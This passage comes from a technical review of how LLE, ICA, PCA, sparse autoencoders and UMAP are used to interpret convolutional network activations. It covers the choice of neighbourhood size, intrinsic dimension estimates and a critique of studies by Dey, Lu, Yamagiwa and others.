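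Doimo also looked for peaks in the density of the images, again with *k* = 30. Layer 34 had a single peak. Two large peaks had appeared by layer 97, and at layer 142 they held 97% of the images. One contained mainly animals and the other mainly artefacts, but the match was loose, scoring 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By layer 145 smaller peaks had appeared for groups such as spiders or four-wheeled vehicles, and by layer 152 there was roughly one peak per class.

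With *k* = 30, an LLE coordinate might therefore separate animals from artefacts at layer 142 but separate single classes near the output. A researcher might mistake this shift from coarse to fine concepts for an effect of *k*, even though *k* is the same in both layers. Near the output, the classes may also be so far apart that the neighbourhood graph splits into disconnected pieces, and the LLE coordinates would then show only which class each image belongs to.

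Classes within one layer can also differ. Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023), in *k\* Distribution*, introduced a measure that shows this. For each image, *k\** is the rank of the first neighbour from a different class. If the nearest six images show the same class and the seventh doesn't, *k\** is 7. They applied it to the final class scores of ResNet-50 for 1,280 images, 80 from each of 16 classes.

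If most images of a class have a high *k\**, the class forms one compact cluster. If most have a low *k\**, the class is split into small clusters with other classes in between. A roughly even spread of values indicates that the class overlaps with others. The pattern varied considerably between classes, so a *k* of 30 could keep each neighbourhood within a single class for a compact class but include images of other classes for a split one. Because the measure requires labels, an unsupervised method cannot use it to choose *k*, though it can help explain an embedding afterwards.

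### The local dimension of a layer

Since *k* has to exceed the surface's dimension *d*, it would help to know *d* for each layer. The usual estimators use the fact that a point's nearest neighbours lie at more similar distances when the surface has more dimensions. TwoNN uses only the two nearest neighbours, at distances *r*₁ and *r*₂. If the density is constant nearby, the average of log(*r*₂/*r*₁) is 1/*d*. An average of 0.05, where the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first, gives an estimate of 20 dimensions.

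In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues used TwoNN to estimate the dimension of the representations of 3,500 ImageNet images in several convolutional classifiers. According to Doimo's summary, the estimate rose in the early layers and then fell to its lowest value at the output. Doimo repeated the analysis on ResNet152 with 90,000 images, using pairs of neighbours from the first and second up to the 256th and 512th. The estimate was highest at layer 34 and about 20 at the output. It decreased as the neighbourhoods grew, most strongly where it had been high. Within single classes, estimates based on the second and fourth neighbours ranged from 13 to 29 at the output.

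*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that the initial rise cannot be a rise in the true dimension. Convolutions, ReLU, pooling and the other common operations are Lipschitz, which means each can stretch distances by at most some fixed factor *L*. All points within distance *r* of an image are therefore within *Lr* of it after the layer. The dimension measures how quickly the share of data within distance *r* vanishes as *r* shrinks. A Lipschitz layer cannot make that share vanish faster, so it cannot raise the dimension. The paper also shows that the estimators fall far below the true value when the dimension is high. In ResNet-34, the estimates rose even within single classes, so a mixture of classes with different dimensions does not explain the pattern.

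*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) suggests how the estimated dimension can rise falsely. If a surface is much longer in one dimension than in the others, a finite sample looks like a line and the estimate is close to 1. A layer that evens out the lengths makes the other dimensions visible, so the estimate rises. On the paper's artificial hierarchical data, the estimates for deep convolutional networks fell steadily with depth.

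The estimates may still be useful for choosing *k*, because LLE uses the same finite sample and neighbours, but they are better treated as lower bounds. Saul and Roweis's rule of about 2*d* neighbours would give a *k* of at least 40 for an estimate of 20, and a larger *k* for layer 34. The estimates for whole images may not apply to single positions, so a researcher who uses one position per image should compute them again.

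A high dimension also makes *k* a poor control over the size of a neighbourhood. Going from 12 to 24 neighbours increases the radius by 41% in two dimensions but only 3.5% in 20. In 20 dimensions, the 12th and 24th neighbours are almost equally far away, so a little noise can swap them. Halving the radius there at the same *k* would take about a million times as many rows.

### Repeated images, hubs and uneven density

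If the matrix includes all 196 positions of a photograph, those rows could form a separate group at any *k* up to 195. One can easily compute the share of neighbours that come from the same photograph and, if it is high, exclude rows from the same photograph from the neighbour search. Near-identical photographs can cause the same problem even with one position per image.

Some rows can also be neighbours of most of the others. At layer 34 of ResNet152, Doimo found one image among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. Such hubs tend to appear in high dimensions, where a point near the centre of the data is closer to most points than they are to each other. The hub images were mostly simple, with dots or blobs on a nearly uniform background. If LLE rebuilt most rows from the same few hubs, its neighbourhoods would no longer be small patches of a surface, and the weights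 would mainly describe how each image differs from a plain one. Counting how often each row is a neighbour would reveal this before anyone interprets the coordinates.

Less extreme differences in density also matter. Wu and Wu show that LLE with a fixed *k* depends on density even with suitable regularisation, because neighbourhoods are wider where rows are sparse. On a two-dimensional surface, a region with a quarter of the density has neighbourhoods with twice the radius, so the same bend in a coordinate causes four times the error. LLE therefore tends to bend its coordinates where rows are plentiful. In photographs, the plentiful rows might come from sky, grass and walls, while rare objects get little detail. Wu and Wu propose correcting for this by dividing each row's error by the square of its neighbourhood's radius.

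### Choosing *k*

Very small and very large values of *k* are the easiest to exclude. If the neighbourhood graph is not strongly connected, either *k* is too small or the groups need separate embeddings. If *k* is so large that the neighbours reconstruct most rows almost exactly, the result may depend mainly on the regularisation.

Without regularisation, the reconstruction error can never increase when *k* does, since the new neighbour can always receive a weight of zero. Choosing the *k* with the lowest error would therefore lead to the case in which every linear function is perfect. In 2002, Kouropteva and colleagues proposed using the reconstruction error to shortlist values of *k* and then comparing distances in the resulting embeddings with the original distances. This comparison is a problem for folded surfaces, because unfolding a surface is supposed to change the straight-line distances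 between its far ends. Another option is to hold out some images, place them in the embedding by interpolation, convert their coordinates back to activations and measure the error in those activations.

Neighbourhood preservation is the share of each row's original neighbours that are still its neighbours in the embedding. *Intrinsic dimensionality detection criterion based on Locally Linear Embedding* reports that with few coordinates LLE preserves the weights but not necessarily the neighbours. It uses a preservation ratio to estimate how many coordinates are needed, and tests this on toy surfaces and greyscale images. To compare values of *k*, one should count the same number of neighbours each time, say 30, whatever *k* LLE used. With 20,000 rows, a random embedding would preserve about 0.15% of these neighbours. PCA with the same number of coordinates is a more demanding baseline.

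Stability across values of *k* is probably the most useful check. Saul and Roweis report that LLE's results are typically similar over a range of *k* whose width depends on the sampling density and the shape of the surface. Comparing embeddings requires aligning them by rotation first. In the edge example, two values of *k* could give the same circle turned by 90 degrees, and their first coordinates would have zero correlation. Stability doesn't prove that an embedding is right, since cluster labels and linear projections can also persist over many values of *k*. It is more convincing if the result also recurs in a new sample of images.

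Theory is little help in choosing a specific *k*. Wu and Wu's result requires *k* to grow with the number of rows, *N*, but more slowly than *N*. On a two-dimensional surface, *k* must also grow faster than √(*N* log *N*), which is about 445 for 20,000 rows. But this condition describes how *k* must grow as *N* increases and doesn't set a minimum for a given *N*, and Saul and Roweis obtained good embeddings of 1,000 points with *k* = 8.

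The worst way to choose *k* is to look at many embeddings and keep the one that seems most meaningful. Twelve values of *k*, five layers and ten coordinates give 600 chances to find something that resembles a concept, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The edge example shows that different values of *k* could produce different plausible concepts from the same activations, so a plausible picture isn't evidence that its *k* was right. It is safer to choose *k* without labels on one set of images, test the match with concepts on another, and publish the results for the other values of *k* too. A single unexplained value is hard to interpret. Thakare and Akugri, for instance, give 12 neighbours and 50 coordinates for LLE in their methods but 50 neighbours and 256 coordinates in their results, which makes it hard to judge how much their reconstruction loss depends on either setting.

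## Experiments with ICA and LLE on image networks

Dey and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct comparison of ICA and LLE on convolutional activations. They were looking for "tuning dimensions", a neuroscience term for image properties that explain much of the variation in a group of neurons' responses. They applied PCA, ICA, non-negative matrix factorisation and LLE to activations, drew synthetic pictures along each component and looked for a property that changed from one picture to the next. ICA worked best, and LLE revealed no such property. This negative result has several possible explanations, some of which have little to do with LLE itself.

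### A bank of filters with known properties

Nobody knows the correct components of a trained layer, so Dey and colleagues first built an artificial layer of 28 Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fade out from the centre. Its weight at position (*x*, *y*) is

exp(−(*x*′² + γ²*y*′²) / 2σ²) cos(2π*x*′/λ + ψ),

where *x*′ = *x* cos θ + *y* sin θ and *y*′ = −*x* sin θ + *y* cos θ are the coordinates after a turn through the angle θ. The exponential makes the stripes fade, 1/λ is their frequency in cycles per pixel, and the phase ψ shifts them sideways. A phase of 0 puts a bright stripe at the centre, while phases of −90° and 90° give edges with light and dark on opposite sides.

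For each filter, Dey and colleagues drew a random frequency between 0.2 and 0.3, an angle between 0° and 90° and a phase between −90° and 90°. They fixed σ at 2 and γ at 1. The filters covered 7 × 7 pixels and moved two pixels at a time, to match the 28 Gabor-like filters in the first layer of InceptionV1. They then ran each decomposition method twice, with three components and with six. The number of components made no difference to the result:

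| Property | PCA | ICA | Non-negative factorisation | LLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | found | found | not found | not found |
| Angle | not found | found | not found | not found |
| Phase | found | found | not found | not found |

"Found" means that Dey and colleagues saw the property change in the pictures along a component, which is weaker than recovering a factor. Frequency, angle and phase varied between the filters, but the images were presumably the ImageNet photographs used in the rest of the study, in which nobody had controlled these properties.

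ICA found a component whose two ends correspond to stripes at different angles. No ICA component of this bank can be a measure of angle, though, because each also depends on contrast. If every input value in a patch doubles, the stripes keep the same angle, but a filter without an added constant responds twice as strongly, with or without ReLU. Every component then doubles too, apart from the constant that centring subtracts.

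Phase is the easiest of the three properties for a linear method. Because cos(*u* + ψ) = cos ψ cos *u* − sin ψ sin *u*, the response of a filter with phase ψ before ReLU is

cos ψ · *e* − sin ψ · *o*,

where *e* and *o* are the responses of two filters with the same frequency and angle, one with cosine stripes and one with sine stripes. Two directions therefore cover every phase exactly. Frequency and angle have no such formula, so it isn't surprising that PCA and ICA both found phase.

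### Why LLE may have found nothing

Dey and colleagues saw no meaningful variation along any component from non-negative matrix factorisation, probably because of how the pictures were drawn. The factorisation adds no means back, and without them cosine similarity gives every positive value of a component the same target, however meaningful the component is. This explanation is simpler than the one they suggested, which was that the ban on negative values could be the cause.

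The drawing step may also have hurt LLE. Dey and colleagues report that the pictures along each LLE coordinate were very different from one another but had no apparent pattern. To draw them, they had to convert LLE coordinates back into activations. They used scikit-learn, which provides this conversion for the other three methods but not for LLE, so they must have added their own, which the paper doesn't describe.

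A poor conversion could easily produce erratic pictures. A sweep along one coordinate can leave the data, as in the circle example. Nearly blank patches are another likely cause. Their activation vectors are all close to zero, so LLE treats them as neighbours even when they point in quite different directions. Since the pictures depend only on direction, neighbouring points could give unrelated pictures. Dey and colleagues mention that most activations in InceptionV1's first layer were zero or close to it, and blank patches were probably common in the filter-bank data too.

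The neighbourhood size, *k*, is another possible cause. The paper doesn't give *k*, the regularisation or the number of rows used for LLE, and it links to an interactive demonstration but not to code for fitting the methods. A million rows would have been very demanding for scikit-learn's LLE, so the sample may have been smaller. If Dey and colleagues kept the program's default of five neighbours, each neighbourhood spanned at most four dimensions, and frequency, angle, phase and contrast would take up all four. With only 28 channels, a *k* above 28 could also be too large, so the useful range of *k* was quite narrow.

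Dey and colleagues write that they left out deep learning methods because they wanted a method that wasn't sensitive to its settings. LLE is also sensitive to its settings, and the paper reports no search over *k*.

Periodicity is a weaker explanation because it doesn't account for frequency, which LLE also failed to recover. Angle and phase repeat, so each may need two LLE coordinates, and pictures along one of them could be hard to interpret.

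LLE may have missed frequency because its range was narrow. For vertical stripes with a phase of 0, the filters with the lowest and highest frequencies have a cosine similarity of about 0.68. For filters at opposite ends of the angle range, with a frequency of 0.25 and a phase of 0, it is about 0.01. The data therefore varies much less along frequency than along angle. LLE returns the smoothest coordinates first, so several coordinates that vary with angle or phase could come before the first one that varies with frequency, and six coordinates may not have been enough to reach it. The narrow frequency range can't explain why LLE missed angle, which should have appeared early.

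The data may also have violated LLE's main assumption, which is that they lie on a smooth surface with few dimensions. Photographs contain corners, textures and blank areas as well as clean stripes, and the filters respond to all of them, so the rows vary in more ways than frequency, angle and phase.

Finally, Dey and colleagues judged every picture by eye, knowing which three properties they hoped to see, and they acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias. This bias is more likely to produce a false success than a false failure, so it casts more doubt on the results for ICA and PCA than on the result for LLE. But someone looking for a steady change along a single coordinate could overlook a property that LLE had spread over two coordinates.

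Poor conversion seems the most likely of these explanations because it would account for the erratic pictures, but an unsuitable *k* is also plausible. Nobody can tell which is right without the settings, and one negative result on one artificial layer isn't enough to show whether LLE works on image networks.

A better test would feed the filter bank several thousand striped images with known frequency, angle and phase. Researchers could run LLE at a range of *k* and measure how well its coordinates together predict each property in new images. This would not require converting the coordinates back to activations or judging the results by eye.

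### The first two layers of InceptionV1

After the filter-bank test, Dey and colleagues dropped LLE and non-negative factorisation and applied PCA and ICA to real layers, with 16 components each. To choose which properties to look for, they drew on a study by Olah and colleagues, who had sorted the channels of these layers into families by hand. The properties were frequency, angle, phase and four colour contrasts (green–purple, orange–blue, green–red and blue–red).

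ICA showed all seven properties in both layers. In the first layer, for example, the pictures along one ICA component showed vertical edges with increasing frequency, and along another, dark-to-light edges changed to light-to-dark ones. PCA missed the green–red contrast in both layers, and frequency in the first layer only.

ICA's lead over PCA is three judgements out of 14, all made by eye. Dey and colleagues suggested that PCA missed angle in the filter bank because its directions must be perpendicular. But PCA found angle in both layers of InceptionV1 under the same restriction, so the restriction can't be the whole explanation.

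The list of properties came from single channels, so the test couldn't show that components reveal anything the channels don't. It also didn't compare the components with random directions, and a random mixture of channels in a layer full of colour detectors might well show some colour contrast too. The second layer contains families, such as hatch textures, for which Dey and colleagues had no hypothesis, so a component for one of those would not have counted as a success.

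Extending the method to deeper layers would take much more work. Dey and colleagues needed about two minutes to interpret each component, and the later layers have at least 192 channels, so interpreting one component per channel would take more than six hours per layer. It is also harder to predict which properties those layers should contain.

### Principal components and single channels in AlexNet

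The same group returned to the subject in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025). This paper compares the principal components of AlexNet's layers with single channels, or with single "neurons" in the fully connected layers, where each unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The ICA and LLE results come from the 2020 paper. The two papers are easy to confuse because Dey and colleagues posted both under the same entry on a preprint server, where the first two versions date from late 2020 and the third from March 2025.

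Dey and colleagues first compared how many principal components and how many neurons it took to explain 80% of the variance in AlexNet's first fully connected layer. It took 2,782 of the layer's 4,096 neurons, or about two thirds, but only 42 principal components, equal to about 1% of the neuron count. PCA can't do worse than individual neurons here, because it chooses the directions with the most variance, but the size of the gap is still informative.

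The second comparison measured the effect on the network's output. Dey and colleagues removed components or neurons one at a time, starting with those of highest variance, and recorded the accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, removing principal components lowered accuracy more than removing neurons. Unlike pictures alone, this result is evidence that the network uses the directions PCA finds. But removing ten principal components also removes more variance than removing ten neurons, so part of the difference is expected. Removing equal amounts of variance would be a fairer comparison.

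For the third comparison, 22 people looked at two sequences of pictures for the same component or neuron, one in order and one shuffled, and had to choose the one with a coherent transition. In every layer, participants were more accurate on average for principal components than for neurons, with the largest differences in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. This test is a clear improvement on the authors' own judgement in 2020 because it has a right answer. However, it measures whether people can see a steady change, which they may be able to do without being able to name what is changing.

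The 2025 study also replaced the synthetic pictures with the real image patches whose activations were closest to each target vector. In *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization*, a master's thesis that covers both projects, Dey (2021) calls the new method "greatly improved" and says it made every layer of AlexNet accessible. This somewhat supports the suspicion that the synthetic pictures were a weak point of the first study. Real patches would also have avoided the conversion problem with LLE.

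Neither the abstract nor the project page of the 2025 paper mentions ICA. The abstract recommends a basis "such as principal components", which could include independent components, but the three comparisons don't show whether ICA would have done better than PCA. ICA run on the same 42 principal components would explain the same total variance, since it only rescales and rotates them. The other two tests could give different results for ICA and PCA, because they depend on the individual directions.

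### ICA on a network's class outputs

Lu applied PCA and ICA to a network's 1,000 class outputs, which avoided the problem of drawing pictures. Each output already has a name, so a component can be read as a list of the classes with the largest weights. Lu studied AlexNet and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) and found similar results for both, but reported only GoogLeNet's.

With 20 components, ICA produced one that dominated for three breeds of terrier and another that dominated for a trolleybus, a minibus and a sports car. Lu called these "dog-ness" and "car-ness". In PCA, the same classes had their weights spread over many components. Lu also picked four classes and, for each, compared the PCA and ICA components with the largest weight on that class. The next four classes on each component were:

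| Class | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|
| Mosque | shoji, trimaran, fire screen, aircraft carrier | barn, planetarium, dome, palace |
| Killer whale | beaver, valley, otter, loggerhead | grey whale, dugong, leatherback turtle, sea lion |
| Model T | strawberry, hay, electric locomotive, scoreboard | car wheel, tractor, disk brake, barn |
| Zebra | tiger, chickadee, school bus, yellow lady's slipper | tiger, triceratops, prairie chicken, warthog |

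The ICA lists are easier to understand, at least for the first three classes. But these are only four examples, and Lu ranked the classes by ICA's reading weights. As in the two-concept example, a class can receive a large reading weight because it helps to cancel another component. The writing directions would show which classes a component raises, and might give different lists.

Lu then used the components to classify photographs from 20,842 classes that the network had never been trained on. The method learned to link the components of the 1,000 known classes to their positions in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and used this to recognise new classes. With 100 components, the correct class was among the top 20 guesses for 8.6% of images using PCA, 8.5% using ICA and 5.2% using random directions. With 900 components, all three scored between 9.6% and 9.7%.

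The tie between PCA and ICA is weak evidence about which method's components are more meaningful. Given the same number of dimensions, their outputs differ only by a rescaling and a rotation, which the linear map in Lu's classifier could largely undo. Lu concluded that PCA was the better choice for this task because it needs much less computation. The lists of classes are more relevant than the accuracy for someone who wants to interpret the components.

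### The same components in different networks

If ICA finds real structure, it should find similar components in different networks. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, tested this on five image models: two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and RegNetY-200MF), two transformers, and ResMLP-12, which is built from fully connected layers.

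They passed 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each class, through every model and took the embedding just before the final layer. They ran ICA separately on each model's embeddings. To match components between two models, they computed the correlation between every component of one and every component of the other over the same photographs. They then paired the two components with the highest correlation, set them aside and repeated this with the rest. One of the transformers, ViT-Base, served as the reference for all the others.

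The matched ICA components had similar patterns of values across the models, while the PCA components matched much less clearly. For example, one ViT-Base component had high values for bottles and beer, and its counterparts in ResMLP-12, in RegNetY-200MF and in the other transformer also had high values for images related to alcoholic drinks. Yamagiwa and colleagues extended the matching to word embeddings using the ImageNet class names, and the corresponding word component had high values for "beer", "bottle" and "wine".

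Identifiability is a reason to expect this advantage over PCA. If two networks linearly encode the same independent, non-Gaussian factors, ICA should recover them from both, whereas PCA's directions depend on how much variance each factor has in each network. Yamagiwa and colleagues showed that ICA is robust to such differences in word embeddings from several languages. When they randomly rotated and rescaled the embeddings, the accuracy of matching English words to their translations fell only from 19.5% to 18.6% with ICA. With PCA, accuracy was below 1% both before and after.

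The evidence for convolutional networks is weaker than the overall result suggests. The detailed correlation plot for image models compares ViT-Base with ResMLP-12, neither of which is convolutional. ResNet-18, which is convolutional, is missing from the list of models that responded to alcoholic drinks. The number of matches isn't informative, because the procedure pairs components even when their correlation is low. It found 276 ICA components with a partner in every model, and 292 such PCA components. The paper's interpretability scores come only from words.

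The networks might also agree because of how they were trained and which photographs were sampled. Four of the five had learned to classify ImageNet, and the sample contained equal numbers of photographs from the same 1,000 classes. Two such networks might share a "beer bottle" component because both had to recognise beer bottles. The component would still be real, but its recurrence wouldn't show that networks trained for other purposes have it. ViT-Base provides some evidence on this point because it learned from images paired with text, without ImageNet labels. Comparing it with a convolutional network trained without labels would be more informative.

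### ICA compared with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have largely replaced ICA in this kind of study. Liu and Han compared the two methods in detail, but on three language models, so their results are only indirect evidence about image networks.

ICA's clearest advantage is that it needs less data and computing power than sparse autoencoders. Liu and Han point to Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for one family of language models. Each autoencoder learned from between 4 and 16 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the whole collection required more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. ICA used a million activation vectors per layer and needed no gradient-based training.

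ICA and sparse autoencoders have different objectives, but they seem to find related directions. Although sparse autoencoders don't explicitly optimise for non-Gaussianity, Liu and Han found that the directions in public sparse autoencoders were much less Gaussian than random directions. ICA components were even less Gaussian, as expected, since ICA does optimise for this. Many ICA components resembled a direction in the autoencoder, but others had no close match.

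Liu and Han also tested how useful the components were. In sparse probing, a simple classifier has to detect a labelled concept from only a few components. ICA was competitive with the public sparse autoencoders and did better than PCA. A second test removes the components most tied to one concept and checks whether a classifier for that concept fails while classifiers for other concepts keep working. ICA did better than the public autoencoders when a small or medium number of components was removed.

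ICA's advantage in the second test may come from having fewer and broader components. Liu and Han observed that ICA components often responded to a range of words related to a concept, whereas autoencoder entries more often responded to a few specific words. If an autoencoder had separate entries for twenty dog breeds and ICA had a single component for dogs, removing the ICA component would affect the whole concept, while removing one autoencoder entry would leave nineteen breeds intact. The autoencoder would be better for telling the breeds apart.

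These results also cast doubt on some earlier comparisons in which ICA did badly. Liu and Han note that one influential study of sparse autoencoders used the standard scikit-learn version of FastICA as its baseline. FastICA often failed to converge in their own tests, so a poor score for ICA could reflect a failed run or a weakness of the method. Anyone who compares ICA with sparse autoencoders on an image network should report whether ICA converged.

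ICA might work better or worse on image networks than on language models. The first layers of InceptionV1 have only 64 channels, so ICA can return at most 64 components there, while a sparse autoencoder could have thousands of entries. But ICA is much easier to fit to 64 channels than to the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small. Liu and Han regard ICA as a first look that takes little compute and helps researchers decide where a sparse autoencoder is worth training, which seems a reasonable use for it on image networks too.

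## Other nonlinear embeddings and curved concepts

LLE is worth the extra effort only if activations contain curved structure that fixed directions describe badly. The most direct evidence from a convolutional network concerns InceptionV1's curve detectors, a family of channels that each respond to curved lines at a particular orientation. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers and found more curve detectors that filled gaps in the family. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, explain the detectors more simply. They found one continuous shape in activation space on which position corresponds to orientation, and all the detectors read from it.

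They also found additional Fourier modes (patterns that repeat two or more times per turn). This resembles the earlier case of a loop that bends through several planes, where PCA needs extra pairs of components and LLE doesn't. The pixels of a rotating line also trace a curve, so curvature alone doesn't show that the network learned anything. An untrained network is therefore a useful control.

### Concept manifolds

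Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a general definition. A concept manifold is a smooth, low-dimensional shape in activation space on which each point stands for one value of a concept, such as one angle or one colour. An activation vector is the sum of one point from each concept that is present:

**a** = Σ **f**ᵢ(*m*ᵢ), over the few concepts *i* that are present,

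where *m*ᵢ is the concept's value and **f**ᵢ turns that value into a pattern across the channels. If every shape is a ray, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Because a curved concept takes up two or more directions, superposition can occur even with fewer concepts than channels. LLE would need a sample that covers the combinations of all the concepts' values, so it would be much easier to separate the contributions first and then embed each one.

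Bhalla and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders make this separation. In the best case, called capture, a small fixed group of directions reconstructs every point of a manifold. In shattering, different directions cover different stretches of it. In dilution, many overlapping directions are active at once, and no small group is enough to reconstruct the manifold. A standard autoencoder needs at least three directions to reconstruct a circle around zero, because the coefficients on its directions can't be negative. Two directions reach only the points between them, while three spaced 120° apart reach the whole plane.

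They first tested this on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. The autoencoder captured the shapes best when it used about four directions per data point. Shapes split into pieces when it used fewer and became diluted when it used more.

The tests on a real network used Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, so they are only indirect evidence about image networks. Its activations for weekdays, years, colours and temperatures formed smooth shapes. Moving the activations from the average for "Wednesday" towards the average for "Thursday" changed the model's predictions gradually, which suggests the model uses the shape. All five types of autoencoder diluted these shapes. For example, some directions for years responded to the last digit and so were active every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

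This could explain why repeated runs of an autoencoder return different directions, since a curve can be divided into pieces in many equally good ways. It also makes individual directions hard to regroup. How often two directions were active together showed whether they belonged to the same manifold, but the angle between them didn't.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues designed block-sparse featurizers, which are autoencoders that group their directions into small blocks. Only a few blocks can be active at once, but the values within an active block can vary freely. On artificial sums of known shapes, a single block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of a shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a standard sparse autoencoder. In DINOv3, a vision transformer, concepts typically had two to four dimensions, and some blocks corresponded to lighting and shadows.

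ICA has a similar extension, called independent subspace analysis. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues note that Hyvärinen and Hoyer used it in 2000 to learn features of natural images that were subspaces instead of single directions. Neither method unrolls a curve within its subspace, but LLE could be run on one subspace at a time. Each would have two to four dimensions instead of dozens, so an ordinary sample might well be dense enough for LLE to work.

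### Regions built from prototypes

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a different geometry for DINOv2, an earlier vision transformer, in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They began with a sparse autoencoder of 32,000 directions, which were less evenly spread than the linear hypothesis would suggest. The activations within single images also varied smoothly between a few extreme points.

They therefore suggest that a concept is a region around prototypes. Each family of concepts has its own prototypes **p**ᵢⱼ, and an activation vector adds up one mixture from each active family:

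**a** = Σᵢ Σⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ**p**ᵢⱼ, with *z*ᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ = 1 for each family *i*.

A patch showing a rabbit might combine a mixture of animal prototypes with a mixture for position and another for depth. LLE's weights also sum to one, but LLE mixes nearby data points and allows negative weights, whereas prototypes are extreme points shared by the whole dataset. Under this hypothesis, strengthening the "rabbit" concept works only until the activations reach the "rabbit" prototype. Pushing further moves them away from activations that real images produce.

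Attention in transformers produces such mixtures. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that sum to one, and the layer adds the heads' outputs. Convolutional layers have no attention heads and their filters can have negative weights, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

The evidence is preliminary even for DINOv2. About ten prototypes per image reconstructed the activations at least as well as the sparse autoencoder, but fitting prototypes to one image is easier than fitting a dictionary to all images. Straight lines between activations left the region occupied by data, while paths through nearest neighbours stayed close to it. Sums of mixtures of prototypes form a convex region, which contains every straight line between its points, so the data must fill only part of that region. Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest that the paths run along the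 convex region's faces, but data lying on a curved surface would explain the result equally well.

They also prove that the final activations don't determine the prototypes. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two triangles and also the sum of three line segments. The same data could therefore come from two families with three prototypes each or from three families with two each.

### What Isomap, t-SNE and UMAP preserve

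Isomap, which Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford introduced in 2000, preserves distances along the surface. It links each row to its nearest neighbours, finds the shortest path through these links between every pair of rows, and looks for coordinates whose straight-line distances match the path lengths. LLE ignores distances between far-apart rows and gives every coordinate the same variance, so Isomap is better at showing how long a surface is in each direction. But one false link between two folds can shorten thousands of paths. Isomap also needs every pairwise distance, and storing these for 20,000 rows takes 3.2 gigabytes.

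t-SNE preserves who is close to whom. It converts distances into probabilities *p*ᵢⱼ that two rows are neighbours, does the same for points on a map to get *q*ᵢⱼ, and moves the points to minimise Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ/*q*ᵢⱼ). Separating true neighbours costs a lot under this formula, while putting strangers together costs much less. Clusters therefore tend to stay intact, but their sizes and the gaps between them mean little. LLE tries to preserve the position of each row relative to its neighbours, which t-SNE doesn't. Unlike an LLE embedding, a t-SNE map can also change with the starting positions.

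UMAP preserves a network of links between neighbouring rows. It scales each row's distances by the spacing around that row, converts them into link strengths, and arranges the points so that linked rows attract each other and other pairs repel. Because of this scaling, sparse and dense regions can look equally crowded on the map. LLE's neighbourhoods also adapt to density when *k* is fixed, but its weights have to reconstruct each row from its neighbours, unlike UMAP's link strengths. UMAP is usually faster than t-SNE on large samples and can place new images on an existing map.

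### A two-dimensional map of a convolutional layer

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter and colleagues used UMAP to lay out activation vectors from InceptionV1 in two dimensions and divided the map into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the original activation vectors and generated a synthetic image to match the average. Averaging the original vectors avoids having to convert map coordinates back into activations, and it would also work with LLE.

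The atlas gave an overview that no list of channels could provide. Animals, plants and buildings occupied different areas, with gradual transitions within each. It also led to predictions that Carter and colleagues could test. The area associated with great white sharks included what looked like a baseball, perhaps because red stitching resembles a shark's teeth and gums. To test this, they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network classified the altered image as a great white shark.

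Reducing hundreds of channels to two coordinates discards much of the information in them. A patch of fur in front of grass can have only one position on the map, so it ends up near fur, near grass, or between them. Averaging the activations in a cell hides their differences, and an average of points on a curved surface can lie off the surface. The map's axes have no meaning of their own, so moving along one doesn't correspond to changing a concept. The atlas also doesn't show that the layer's activations lie on a curved surface, because UMAP would draw a smooth map of flat data too.

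### Replacing linear factorisation with a variational autoencoder

In *TraNCE*, Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue that the linear factorisations used by ICE and CRAFT miss complex relationships between channels. They replace these factorisations with a variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns each activation vector into a probability distribution over a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from a sample of that distribution. They train it to reconstruct activations accurately while keeping the distributions close to a standard normal, so that nearby codes give similar activations.

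They trained a separate autoencoder for each class, with 32 concepts. The main score averages two measures. Fidelity measures how closely the network's predictions from the rebuilt activations match the original predictions, and coherence measures how consistently the two sets of predictions vary together. The scores below are percentages:

| Network | Class | Best linear method | TraNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
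| ResNet-50 | Australian kelpie | 98.7 (CRAFT) | 98.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Chihuahua | 99.0 (CRAFT) | 99.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Macaw | 99.3 (CRAFT) | 99.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Eagle | 99.3 (ICE with PCA) | 99.1 |
| InceptionV3 | Australian kelpie | 98.3 (CRAFT) | 98.2 |
| InceptionV3 | Chihuahua | 99.1 (CRAFT) | 99.3 |
| InceptionV3 | Macaw | 99.0 (ICE with PCA) | 99.2 |
| InceptionV3 | Eagle | 99.3 (ICE with PCA) | 99.6 |

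TraNCE scored higher in five of the eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.3 points. Elsewhere in the paper, its scores for the same networks and classes have margins of ±0.6 to ±2.2 points, so the result is practically a tie. These results don't support Akpudo and colleagues' claim to prove that a valid decomposition should be nonlinear. If anything, they show how well 32 linear components can reproduce the predictions for a single class.

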